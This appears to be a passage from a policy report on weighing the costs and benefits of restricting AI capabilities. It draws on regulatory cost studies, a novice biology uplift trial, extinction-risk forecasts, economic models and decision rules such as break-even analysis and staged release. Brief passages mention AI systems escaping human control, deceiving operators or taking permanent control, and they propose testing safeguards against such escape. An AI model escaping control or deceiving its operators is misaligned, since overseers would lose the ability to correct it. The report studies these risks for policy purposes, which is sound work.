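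Simpson instead tested whether later costs rose one for one with the estimates. Only 18 rules had usable figures. The later cost rose by about $0.95 for each extra dollar in the estimate, with a margin of error from roughly $0.77 to $1.13. That range easily includes $1, so there was no clear bias, but it is wide enough that the test could have missed a moderate one. Individual estimates were often far off. One rule cost almost five times its estimate and another less than a tenth. Simpson considered this inaccuracy a more important finding than the lack of clear bias.

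### Whether agencies inflate benefits

Critics of regulation argue that agencies exaggerate benefits and understate costs to sell their rules. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, relies partly on a study by Si Kyung Seong and John Mendeloff of six OSHA safety rules from the 1980s and 1990s. OSHA had overestimated the number of deaths that each rule would prevent. It expected a rule on electrical work to save 97 lives a year, for example, out of 235 deaths. Seong and Mendeloff could find support for only 135 deaths a year, so the rule would have had to prevent more than 70% of them. OSHA also predicted about 42 fewer deaths from a rule on scaffolding, but deaths fell by only four between 1996 and 2002. (A raw count can hide an improvement if more people are working on scaffolds.)

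There is reasonably good evidence that agencies exaggerate benefits. In the case studies that Morgenstern summarizes, agencies overestimated benefits in ten cases and underestimated them in six. One of those studies found no detectable effect from a federal rule meant to keep salmonella out of eggs. The agencies' motives are harder to establish. OSHA, for example, had to assume that every employer would obey its rules, which Harrington and Morgenstern think may explain part of the error.

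The claim that agencies understate costs has much less support. The article reports the counts for benefits from Morgenstern's project but omits the counts for costs, where overestimates outnumbered underestimates ten to two. A better argument for the claim is that advance and later estimates leave out the same costs, such as managers' time, discouraged investment and products that nobody develops. Models of the whole economy suggest that, in the long run, US environmental regulation costs society 30–50% more than firms spend on complying. Comparing two estimates that both omit these costs can make the advance estimate look accurate when it is much too low.

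### What carries over to AI

The retrospective studies are most useful for AI rules that require testing, documentation or reporting. Even for these rules, errors may be larger than those the studies found. Morgenstern notes that prediction is harder when technology is changing rapidly, and AI changes faster than pollution-control technology. *Three Myths about Federal Regulation* says that US environmental rules have better cost-benefit analyses than other federal rules, so a new AI agency might well do worse than the EPA.

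The studies contain little evidence on the value of a product that never went on sale. Some cover bans, but on chemicals that already had buyers. The cost of those bans depended largely on the available substitutes, and the results for two pesticides were very different.

In 1986 EPA banned dinoseb, a weedkiller, and predicted that peanut farmers would lose about $70 million in the first year. It then let farmers in several southern states use paraquat, a more cost-effective weedkiller, and those farmers saved about $400,000 a year. In 1988 EPA estimated that a complete ban on aldicarb, an insecticide, would cost $135 million. It correctly predicted which products potato farmers would use instead but overestimated how well those products would work. A plant virus spread, which alone may have cost potato farmers more than $100 million, even though potatoes accounted for only about 15% of aldicarb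 use. EPA later allowed aldicarb again in some places.

For an AI restriction, the analyst should therefore ask what users would do instead and whether anyone has tested that alternative on the same task. The aldicarb case shows that the existence of a substitute is not enough. Customers who lost Claude Fable 5 had an obvious substitute in Anthropic's older models. The substitute is less obvious if AI that automates AI research is banned, because the alternative is mostly human researchers, who are scarce and slower.

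As in the asbestos case, the analyst also has to ask whether the substitute is safer. Paraquat itself harms the environment, so the dinoseb ban achieved less than EPA had expected. Suppose patients who cannot have the automatic dosing system use software that needs a doctor's approval for each change. Each patient then gains $70 a year instead of $100, and makers earn $30 per patient instead of $50. For a million patients, the ban costs $50 million a year instead of $150 million. If the software causes four deaths a year, the ban prevents eight deaths instead of twelve, a benefit worth $80 million. The estimated effect of the ban changes from a net loss of $30 million a year to a net gain of $30 million. If the software were as dangerous as the banned system, the ban would still cost $50 million a year but prevent no deaths.

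### Adjusting an estimate by comparable cases

An analyst can use past errors to adjust a new estimate of compliance cost. The steps below use the $20 million testing rule for dosing systems.

The analyst should decide which old rules are comparable before looking at how their estimates turned out. Here, a comparable rule must require firms to change or monitor what they do, must not rely on tradable permits, and must have figures for the same cost from before and after it took effect. The analyst also excludes rules that firms widely disobeyed, because the adjustment for compliance is made separately. Eight cases that Harrington and colleagues describe meet these conditions.

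| Rule | Advance estimate | Later figure | Later figure ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride at work, 1974 | $1 billion | $228–278 million | 0.25 |
| Cotton dust at work, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | 0.30 |
| Cleaner gasoline in California, 1991 | 12–17 cents a gallon | 5.4 cents | 0.37 |
| Low-emission cars in California, 1990 | $170 a car | $83 | 0.49 |
| Asbestos at work, 1972 | About $150 million a year | $75 million a year | 0.50 |
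| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | $6 million a year | 0.53 |
| Cleaner gasoline, federal rule, 1994 | 2.3 cents a gallon | 1.8–2.3 cents | 0.88 |
| Water monitoring in Ontario, 1988 | C$43.6 million | C$50.9 million | 1.17 |

Multiplying the $20 million estimate by the average ratio, 0.56, would lower it to about $11 million, which is probably too large a correction. The sample is small and favors overestimates, and OSHA's rule on ethylene oxide, which cost slightly more than predicted, is missing only because the source gives no later figure. The cotton dust and asbestos rules cost less than predicted partly because OSHA had overestimated the number of workers affected or their exposure, so the benefits were smaller too.

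Simpson's test found no clear bias, which supports a ratio of 1. Giving the two results equal weight produces a ratio of 0.78 and a central estimate of about $16 million. The equal weighting is a judgment, so the analyst should also show the result with other weights.

The range matters more than the central estimate. The lowest and highest ratios in the table give testing costs of $5 million and $23 million. Eight cases are too few to reveal a rare, very large overrun, so the analyst should also try the worst one in Simpson's sample, almost five times the estimate, which gives about $97 million. The testing rule's expected benefit is $60 million, so the rule would be worthwhile anywhere in the ordinary range but not in the extreme case. It stops being worthwhile when testing costs more than three times the original estimate.

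The analyst then adjusts for compliance. If the analyst expects makers serving 80% of patients to comply, the cost and the benefit both fall by a fifth. The cost falls from $16 million to about $12 million and the benefit from $60 million to $48 million. The net benefit is then about $36 million, slightly less than the original $40 million. Lowering only the cost would have raised the net benefit to $48 million.

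Choosing among several options can introduce an error in the opposite direction, making costs look too low. Suppose three versions of a rule would each cost $100 million, but the estimates are $70 million, $100 million and $130 million. A government that picks the version with the lowest estimate will spend 43% more than it expected, even though the three estimates are right on average. Economists have described this effect in military purchasing, and Harrington and colleagues see no reason it would not apply to regulation. If officials chose an AI rule mainly because it had the lowest estimate, the analyst should hesitate to reduce that estimate further.

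The analyst should not apply any of these ratios to the $150 million a year in forgone benefits from banning the dosing system. The ratios describe how firms coped with rules while staying in business, and a ban leaves the makers with nothing to sell. The analyst can instead estimate the forgone benefits twice, first assuming no substitute and then assuming the best tested substitute, and report the harm expected in each case.

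## Estimating the harm avoided

The dosing example started from a known toll of twelve deaths a year. For a real capability that nobody has used, the analyst has to build that figure from three factors:

harm avoided = probability of the harm without the restriction × size of the harm × share of it that the restriction prevents.

As with the Sanders-Casar bill, the result depends mostly on the probabilities, and expert forecasts of an AI catastrophe differ more than fortyfold.

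Harm is easier to estimate when it is defined narrowly. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, splits risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and complains that warnings of extinction leave the hazard vague. He argues that "AI" means too many things to have a probability, and asks what outcome would be "similarly bad" to extinction. An analyst could more usefully estimate, for example, the chance that someone uses a language model to make a virus that kills a million people by 2035.

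### Trials and capability tests

The best evidence on whether AI helps novices do dangerous laboratory work comes from a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They gave 76 participants access to the internet alone and 77 access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, the participants used a harmless virus to work without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

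The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so, which is not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks in the trial, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

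This result is weak evidence that AI gives no help, because only nine people finished the core tasks. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

It is weaker still as evidence about newer models. The participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, which often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents. A later model that gets these right could remove the obstacle that stopped most people. Users also learn. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine, and an attacker with some training would know better what to ask. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. (The trial was also easier than a real attack in one way, since participants did not have to find a laboratory or buy materials.)

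Like the gain-of-function assessment, the trial measures relative risk. Suppose that without AI there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a successful attack by novices, and AI makes an attack 1.4 times as likely to succeed. AI then adds 0.4 in 1,000 to the annual chance. Using the trial's range, the change would be between a reduction of 0.26 in 1,000 and an increase of 1.6 in 1,000. If the chance without AI is one in a million, these changes are a thousand times smaller, and no trial of novices can show which baseline chance is right.

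Developers' capability tests are cheaper, so companies can run them on each new model before release. Many are sets of expert questions about virology or laboratory methods, and leading models already outscore experts on some of them. Other tests involve people. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that participants who used Claude Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. A few weeks later, the AI group in the laboratory trial could use models from the same series but finished the core tasks no more often than the control group, which suggests that writing a good plan is much easier than carrying one out.

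Capability tests are therefore a poor guide to the probability of harm, but they can show how far an old trial still applies. If a new model scores about the same as the mid-2025 models, the analyst can use the trial's estimate of 1.4 with some confidence. If it scores far higher, especially on the sequence problems the novices failed to solve, the analyst should raise the estimate and commission another trial. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried as hard as an attacker would to get good answers.

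### How far expert forecasts differ

No trial can measure the chance that AI escapes human control and kills everyone, so estimates of extinction risk rest on judgment. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* collects several published estimates, including those of the philosophers Toby Ord and Joseph Carlsmith. The table adds the median answers from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants, who included specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-term questions), debated one another for months.

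| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Equivalent per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.4% |
| Ord | AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 1% |
| Carlsmith | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 | Over 10% | Over 2% |

The last column assumes that the risk is the same in every decade, which is convenient but probably wrong. Even so, the highest estimate is more than 40 times the lowest. Surveys of AI researchers give estimates closer to the high end. In one that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, but the question had no time limit.

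The term "existential catastrophe" also covers more than human extinction. It means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without anyone dying, for instance if AI systems took permanent control but left people alive. An analyst who multiplies Ord's 10% by the value of everyone's life assumes that such a catastrophe would always kill everyone.

Nobody has a track record in forecasting extinction, so the best available check is how well the same kinds of people forecast related questions. They have underestimated the speed of AI progress. Shulman and Thornley note that on two of four AI benchmarks, results in June 2022 fell outside the 90% range that forecasters had given ten months earlier. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical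 Olympiad by 2025, and two systems did so in July 2025.

Forecasters underestimated how well AI models would do on tests, but they overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory trial. Experts and superforecasters expected AI to more than double the share of participants who finished the core tasks, from 12% in the internet group to 27% in the AI group. Both figures were too high. A catastrophe may depend on both what models can do and what novices can do with them, so it would be wrong to raise every forecast of AI risk just because forecasters were slow to see AI progress.

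Answers can also depend on wording. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. When the question was about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the estimate rose to 122 years.

### What avoiding a 1% risk is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, made the best-known estimate of the harm. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), he starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies put on a statistical life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). People would be paying to protect all their remaining years, so they could spread the cost over time. Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of income each year might be justified if the danger comes within 10 to 20 years.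 He points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of roughly 0.3%, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. Jones's fuller model asks how much to spend when money removes only part of it. Society spends a share x of its income for T years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The risk is

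δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)],

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that unlimited spending could remove, and α measures how well spending works. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half and T is ten years. Jones sets α so that spending a whole year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. Society should keep spending until another dollar of lost consumption is worth more than the lives it would save.

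| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| $5 million per life instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Also counting as many future people as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges, such as a risk between 0% and 2%. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in 33.1% of the runs it was zero. Those runs combined a small risk with spending that did little to reduce it. As an approximation, the model recommends spending nothing if

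ξ × T × W < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and W is the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, W is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If only a tenth of the risk were removable instead of half, it would be 0.6, and if the total risk were 0.1%, it would be 0.3. The best spending is zero in both cases.

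These percentages are hard to reconcile with the $100,000 that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. According to the model's own risk formula, that spending removes about a third of the 1% risk, a reduction worth only about $33,000. The discrepancy appears to come from mismatched units, because the draft counts the safety gained from ten years of spending but only one year of the consumption given up to pay for it.

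Counting all ten years of cost removes T from the condition above and makes its left side 0.3, so the baseline recommendation becomes zero. By the model's exact equation, spending would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 2.4% a decade, which is higher than three of the four forecasts in the earlier table and close to the fourth.

Large spending could still be right if it reduces risk more than Jones assumes. In his baseline, removing half of the removable risk takes a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion. If a tenth of that were enough, optimal spending in the corrected model would be about 2% of GDP a year, or nearly $600 billion. Nobody has measured how effectively spending reduces the risk, so Jones assumed a figure.

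(Jones wrote the draft while at Stanford. According to the author's note in Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of a later article, he has been on leave since June 30, 2026, as a paid employee of Anthropic.)

### The share that a restriction prevents

An analyst has even less evidence about how much risk a legal restriction would remove. Suppose a ban covers developers who account for 60% of the risk and halves the risk from their systems, which removes 30% of the total. If a third of the removed risk moves to foreign laboratories (leakage), the net reduction falls to 20%.

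Part of this share is measurable before deployment. The laboratory trial compared unfiltered models with no models at all. If Hong and colleagues had added a third group whose models had the usual filters, they could have measured how much of any extra help the filters blocked. A fourth group with freely downloadable models could have shown what people could still do if a law restricted only the best commercial ones. For loss of control, the closest equivalent is to test whether a proposed safeguard stops current models from escaping or deceiving their operators in exercises. The result would be useful, but the same safeguard might fail against stronger models.

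### The case for accepting a large cost

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They combine Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together, these estimates imply a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, or about 1.85% a decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion of the world's roughly nine billion people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

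If a life is valued at $10 million, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $5,600 to each American, or $1.9 trillion in total. The benefit would exceed the cost even if a government spent hundreds of billions of dollars to achieve that reduction.

Shulman and Thornley count only people alive today, because counting future generations in full would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Their argument depends heavily on Ord's estimate for AI, which accounts for more than half of the combined risk. It is strongest for the measures they list, such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and safer laboratories, because these take nothing useful away from anyone. A ban on a valuable capability takes away its benefits, so it has to prevent more harm to be worthwhile.

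Justin Wolfers, an economist at the University of Michigan, has argued for accepting economic losses from slowing AI. *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (Wolfers, 2026) responds to the worry that so much of the American economy now depends on AI's success. Wolfers thinks Americans should be more comfortable with losing their bet on AI, because the money invested amounts to only a year or two of economic growth. He argues that the possible gains and losses from very powerful AI are in the quadrillions or quintillions of dollars, so a loss of trillions in 2026 has "too few zeros".

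Estimates in the quadrillions of dollars are easy to reach, since the world's eight billion lives come to about $80 quadrillion at $10 million each. Using the American value everywhere is generous, because poorer people can pay less to avoid risk. Wolfers is right that investors' losses should not decide the matter. But he also thinks AI might bring longer lives and extraordinary growth, and a restriction could delay or prevent those too. Both the potential harms and the potential benefits are very large, so the comparison still depends on how much risk the restriction removes.

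### Objections to the figures

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about small risks, often using the extra pay that workers get for slightly more dangerous jobs. That evidence is disputed. *the myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, sides with the economist Peter Dorman, who denies that workers in dangerous jobs get higher wages to make up for the risk.

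The $10 million value of a life is also hard to extend to extinction. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death can't necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, and nobody on an ordinary income could pay $5 million to avoid a 50% risk. This suggests that multiplying by $10 million overstates what people would pay to avoid large risks. But people who accept a risky job expect their children and their country to survive them, and many would presumably pay more to prevent a death that came with everyone else's. Nobody knows which effect is larger, but halving the value of a life would only halve the benefit, whereas estimates of the probability differ fortyfold.

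That disagreement is the basis of a more serious objection, that an invented probability makes a guess look like a measurement. For example, the share of Jones's simulation runs with no spending depends on the ranges he chose. It fell from 33.1% to 12.8% when he raised the maximum risk from 2% to 10%, so the 33.1% should not be read as the probability that spending is wasteful.

Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates need not be accurate, because the risk often only has to exceed some low value to justify action. This argument works well for cheap precautions but less well for expensive restrictions, where the required risk may fall in the middle of the range that experts dispute. A government that leaves extinction out of its appraisal has in effect set the probability at zero, so declining to give a number doesn't solve the problem. The analyst can at least show the benefit under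 several named forecasts, or use break-even analysis.

Jones assumes that developers will build AI whatever happens and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Avoiding a 1% risk is worth the same if a ban removes it, but his model doesn't estimate how much risk a ban would remove or what the lost AI would have been worth.

An earlier paper is closer to the question a ban raises. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked what risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. The answer depends on how much they gain from becoming richer. If every doubling of consumption is worth the same to them, they might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for very large gains. If the benefit of extra consumption levels off, they should accept only much smaller risks, even if AI could make them infinitely rich. Jones also found that fairly large risks can be worth taking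 if AI lengthens lives, as Bostrom's results assume.

### When the worst case dominates

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under some conditions, the expected harm from a catastrophe has no finite value. He was writing about climate change, but the mathematics applies to any poorly understood risk.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a $1 billion harm, which adds $100 million to the expected loss. If a harm ten times as large is always 20 times less likely, the larger harms add $50 million, then $25 million, and so on, bringing the total to $200 million. If it is only five times less likely, they add $200 million, then $400 million, then $800 million, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call the second pattern "fat-tailed" because the probability of extreme outcomes falls so slowly.

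Weitzman argued that scarce data can produce a fat tail. Even if extreme outcomes are actually very unlikely, an analyst with few observations can't be sure how widely outcomes vary, and allowing for that uncertainty makes the extremes more likely in the forecast. He also assumed that the harm from losing another dollar grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Together these assumptions imply that society should give up almost everything it has today to make the worst case slightly less bad. A new AI capability seems to fit the assumption of scarce data well, since it has almost no track record.

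The main reply, made by the economist William Nordhaus and others, is that the result holds only if losses have no upper limit. People accept a small risk of death for a modest sum whenever they drive to work, so they don't treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad. Once the analyst sets a maximum loss, the expected loss is finite. If the maximum in the example is $1 quadrillion, the expected loss with the fat tail is about $12.7 billion.

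That is still more than 60 times the total with the thin tail, and half of it comes from a single outcome with a probability of about 6 in a million. Nordhaus's reply makes the estimate finite, but the result still depends mostly on the largest harm the analyst allows and how quickly the probabilities fall as harm increases, which are the inputs with the least evidence.

The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argued in 2015 that a society facing several possible catastrophes can't decide separately whether to prevent each one, because preventing them all could cost more than it can afford, even if preventing any one might pass a cost-benefit test on its own. For an AI restriction, the other catastrophes include any that the restricted systems might have helped prevent, such as a natural pandemic.

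## Choosing a decision rule when the estimates do not settle the matter

A government may know roughly what a restriction would cost while forecasts of the risk it would reduce differ by a factor of forty. More research is unlikely to narrow that range before a vote, so officials need a rule for deciding without an agreed estimate. The available rules require different information, and one that works well for a dosing system can work badly for a model whose weights anyone can copy.

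### Break-even analysis

In a break-even analysis, the analyst works out how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost, then asks whether a benefit that large is plausible. The 2003 Circular A-4 recommends this when an agency can't quantify important effects. The Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism, because it could estimate what a security measure would cost but not how many attacks it would prevent.

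For a catastrophe, the formula is

required reduction in risk = cost of the restriction ÷ harm if the catastrophe happens.

Suppose a restriction costs $300 billion and the catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans. At $10 million a life, the harm is $3.4 quadrillion. The restriction is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by at least about 0.009 percentage points, or one chance in 11,000.

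That threshold is a reduction in risk, while most published forecasts estimate the level of risk, so it may be harder to reach than it looks. The level of risk needed to justify the restriction depends on what share of the risk the restriction would remove, which nobody has measured. It also depends on whether the $300 billion is the total cost or the cost in each of ten years.

| Share of the risk removed | Risk needed if the cost is $300 billion | Risk needed if the cost is $3 trillion |
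|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.018% | 0.18% |
| 20% | 0.044% | 0.44% |
| 5% | 0.18% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 0.88% | 8.8% |

The four risk forecasts compared earlier range from 0.05% to just over 2% a decade. A restriction that removes 20% of the risk and costs $300 billion passes the cost-benefit test under all four, but one that removes 5% and costs $3 trillion passes only under the highest.

The 0.009 figure is also based on the largest possible harm. If the catastrophe killed a million people, the restriction would have to lower its probability by 3 percentage points. The figure also applies only if the restriction prevents the catastrophe. At a 3% discount rate, postponing a harm by two years reduces its present value by only about 6%, so a pause that only delayed the catastrophe would have to delay a risk about 17 times as large.

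When the break-even reduction in risk is very small, side effects of the same size can also cancel it. A restriction might raise some other risk of catastrophe by 0.009 points, for instance by giving the lead to a less careful developer or by delaying a vaccine. Nobody can measure effects that small. A tiny break-even figure therefore shows that money is not the main issue, but not that the restriction lowers the total risk.

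The method works best when people can compare the answer with experience. The testing rule for dosing systems costs $20 million a year, so it has to prevent two of the twelve expected deaths to justify its cost. Doctors and engineers could give a useful opinion on whether it would.

### The value of waiting

Break-even analysis treats the decision as a single yes or no, but a government can often wait a year and decide then. Waiting has a value of its own if a mistake would be permanent and more information is coming. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The standard example is wild land. Development is permanent, so preserving the land for now keeps the choice open until people know more about what it is worth.

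Analysts had usually averaged the uncertain future benefits and compared developing the land now with never developing it. Fisher (1997) admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* to having done the same. This shortcut leaves out the choice to wait and so misses the option value.

Suppose people could use a new AI system for two years, and each year of use is worth 100. With probability p, releasing it causes an irreversible harm of 2,000. A year of study before release would reveal whether the harm will occur.

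- Releasing now is worth 200 − 2,000p.
- Waiting a year, then releasing the system only if it is safe, is worth 100 × (1 − p).
- Never releasing it is worth nothing.

Waiting is better than releasing now when p exceeds 100 ÷ 1,900, or about 5.3%. An analyst who compared only releasing now with never releasing would approve the system at any p below 10%. At 8%, releasing now is worth 40 and waiting is worth 92, so the option value is 52.

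The gain from waiting disappears if the government learns nothing during the year. It then faces the same 8% risk with only one year of benefits left, and releasing the system is worth 100 − 160, or −60. It would have done better to release the system at once. If the study sometimes misses the harm, the value of waiting falls between these two cases. In this example, waiting can be the best choice only if the study has at least a 53% chance of detecting a harm that exists. Option value is therefore a much weaker argument for a moratorium that funds no research than for one that does. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise states that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the uncertainty.

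Waiting also protects people only if nobody else releases the system. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a foreign developer releases it during the year, which would cause the same harm as a domestic release but bring domestic users no benefit that year. Waiting then beats releasing now only if p is above 10.5%. If the chance of a foreign release is 90%, p has to be above 53%.

Delaying a capability can also do permanent damage. If the lost year costs a further 50 because researchers leave for good, the original threshold rises from 5.3% to 7.9%. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy, where waiting may save money on unnecessary controls but lets any warming continue. Barnett makes a similar argument against waiting to regulate AI, warning that governments may lose the ability to restrain it. Option value can therefore support either restricting a capability or allowing it,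 depending on which mistake is harder to undo.

There are few estimates of how much option value matters in practice. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary values correctly. It mattered more in a survey about water quality in an Iowa lake, where 158 people valued the chance to wait a year and learn more at over 75% of what they would pay to improve the water. An analyst who calculates an option value should not add it to the benefits, because it is only the difference in value between waiting and the best choice without waiting.

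The lesson that irreversibility calls for caution has exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the lesson holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one year to another.

### Learning by testing or by use

The example assumed that researchers could discover the harm without releasing the system. Economists who have modeled AI adoption reach different conclusions largely because they differ on this assumption.

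Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a technology that grows faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. If a disaster comes, some sectors can't switch back. A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output is greater than

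chance that a disaster is coming × yearly chance that it arrives × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck.

In the numerical example, the first three figures are 20%, 5% and 50%, which multiply to 0.5% a year. The 20% figure falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. Adoption is therefore slow at first and speeds up later. Adoption reaches every sector in about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year.

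If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, the best adoption path takes almost 60 years. A technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the harm grows with the technology's capabilities and never ends for sectors that are stuck with it. At their 4% discount rate, a permanent harm that grows by 3.8% a year has a present value of 500 times its first-year amount, compared with 71 times at 2.6% growth. Sectors where the harm is smaller than the technology's output should instead adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

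The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their conclusions. The model works only if the discount rate is higher than the growth rate, so with a 4% discount rate it can't represent even the 5.4% growth in the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues. It also leaves out foreign rivals, an objection that Quartz attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen.

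The policy advice depends less on the exact figures. Firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. A uniform tax would slow adoption in every sector but couldn't change which sectors adopt it first, whereas a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors could.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models two periods in which people discover harm only through use. If a third of potential users have the system, any harm has a one-in-three chance of being discovered. The table applies the model to the earlier example, but with a harm of 1,000 for each year in which everyone uses the system.

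| | Users can stop | Users can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| A year's study reveals the harm | Release now if p is below 10%; otherwise wait | Release now if p is below 5.3%; otherwise wait |
| Only use reveals the harm | Release to everyone if p is below 18%; otherwise to nobody | Release to everyone if p is below 5.3%, to some people if it is between 5.3% and about 12%, and to nobody above that |

Suppose users can stop using the system, only use reveals the harm, and the probability that the system is harmful, p, is 15%. The expected value of the first year is 100 − 150, or −50. There is also an 85% chance that the system proves safe and yields another 100 in the second year, which adds 85, so releasing it is worth 35 in total. The government accepts an expected loss in the first year to learn whether the system is safe. If users can't stop and p is 10%, the best choice is to release the system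 to half of them, which gives an even chance of discovering the harm before the other half is exposed.

Gans expects laboratory testing to work well where a product performs much the same in the laboratory and in the market, as drugs and building materials do. It works less well where people change their behavior in response to the product. A test can show whether an AI tutor gives correct answers, but not whether students who have one stop studying.

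By this standard, researchers can learn a lot before release about how much an AI model could help someone develop biological weapons, for instance through trials with a harmless virus. Learning from use after release suits harms that start small and stop when the product is withdrawn, but not a catastrophe that nobody would survive, unless smaller incidents give warning first.

### Limited tests and speed limits

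A small test can keep some of the safety of waiting while providing some of the information that comes from use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that the best policy in their model has two stages. If the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator first limits the system to a set number of users. It then uses the results to decide whether to approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a developer running such a test voluntarily.

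They assume that a fairly small test can be informative. In one version of their formula, if a test with a million users is certain to produce useful information, a test with 250,000 users has a 50% chance of doing so, and one with 10,000 users has a 10% chance. The first users add the most to that chance, so a regulator can learn something while exposing few people.

Guerreiro and colleagues also explain why a tax would work less well than a cap on the number of users, which limits developers whatever they believe about safety. A developer who is sure that a system is safe expects never to pay for damage, so the threat of liability has little effect. The regulator could charge a tax in advance, but the correct tax would be higher for more optimistic developers, so each would have a reason to pretend to be worried.

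The result assumes a single developer and a release that the regulator can reverse. It also uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate outcomes, so a policy that looks efficient may be a mistake if the regulator is wrong about the risk. For irreversible releases, Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should either allow or forbid the system, but they reach this conclusion by ignoring the second period. In Gans's model, a partial release can still be worthwhile because it protects people who have not yet started using the system.

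Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study irreversible growth in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, people learn both from use and from the passage of time. The regulator doesn't know how much the developer knows or exactly what the developer wants. The best policy in the model is an adaptive speed limit, where the regulator caps how far the technology may expand in each period and revises the cap as information arrives. For example, a regulator might allow 10,000 users in the first three months, then raise the limit to 100,000 if nothing has gone wrong or keep it at 10,000 if something has.

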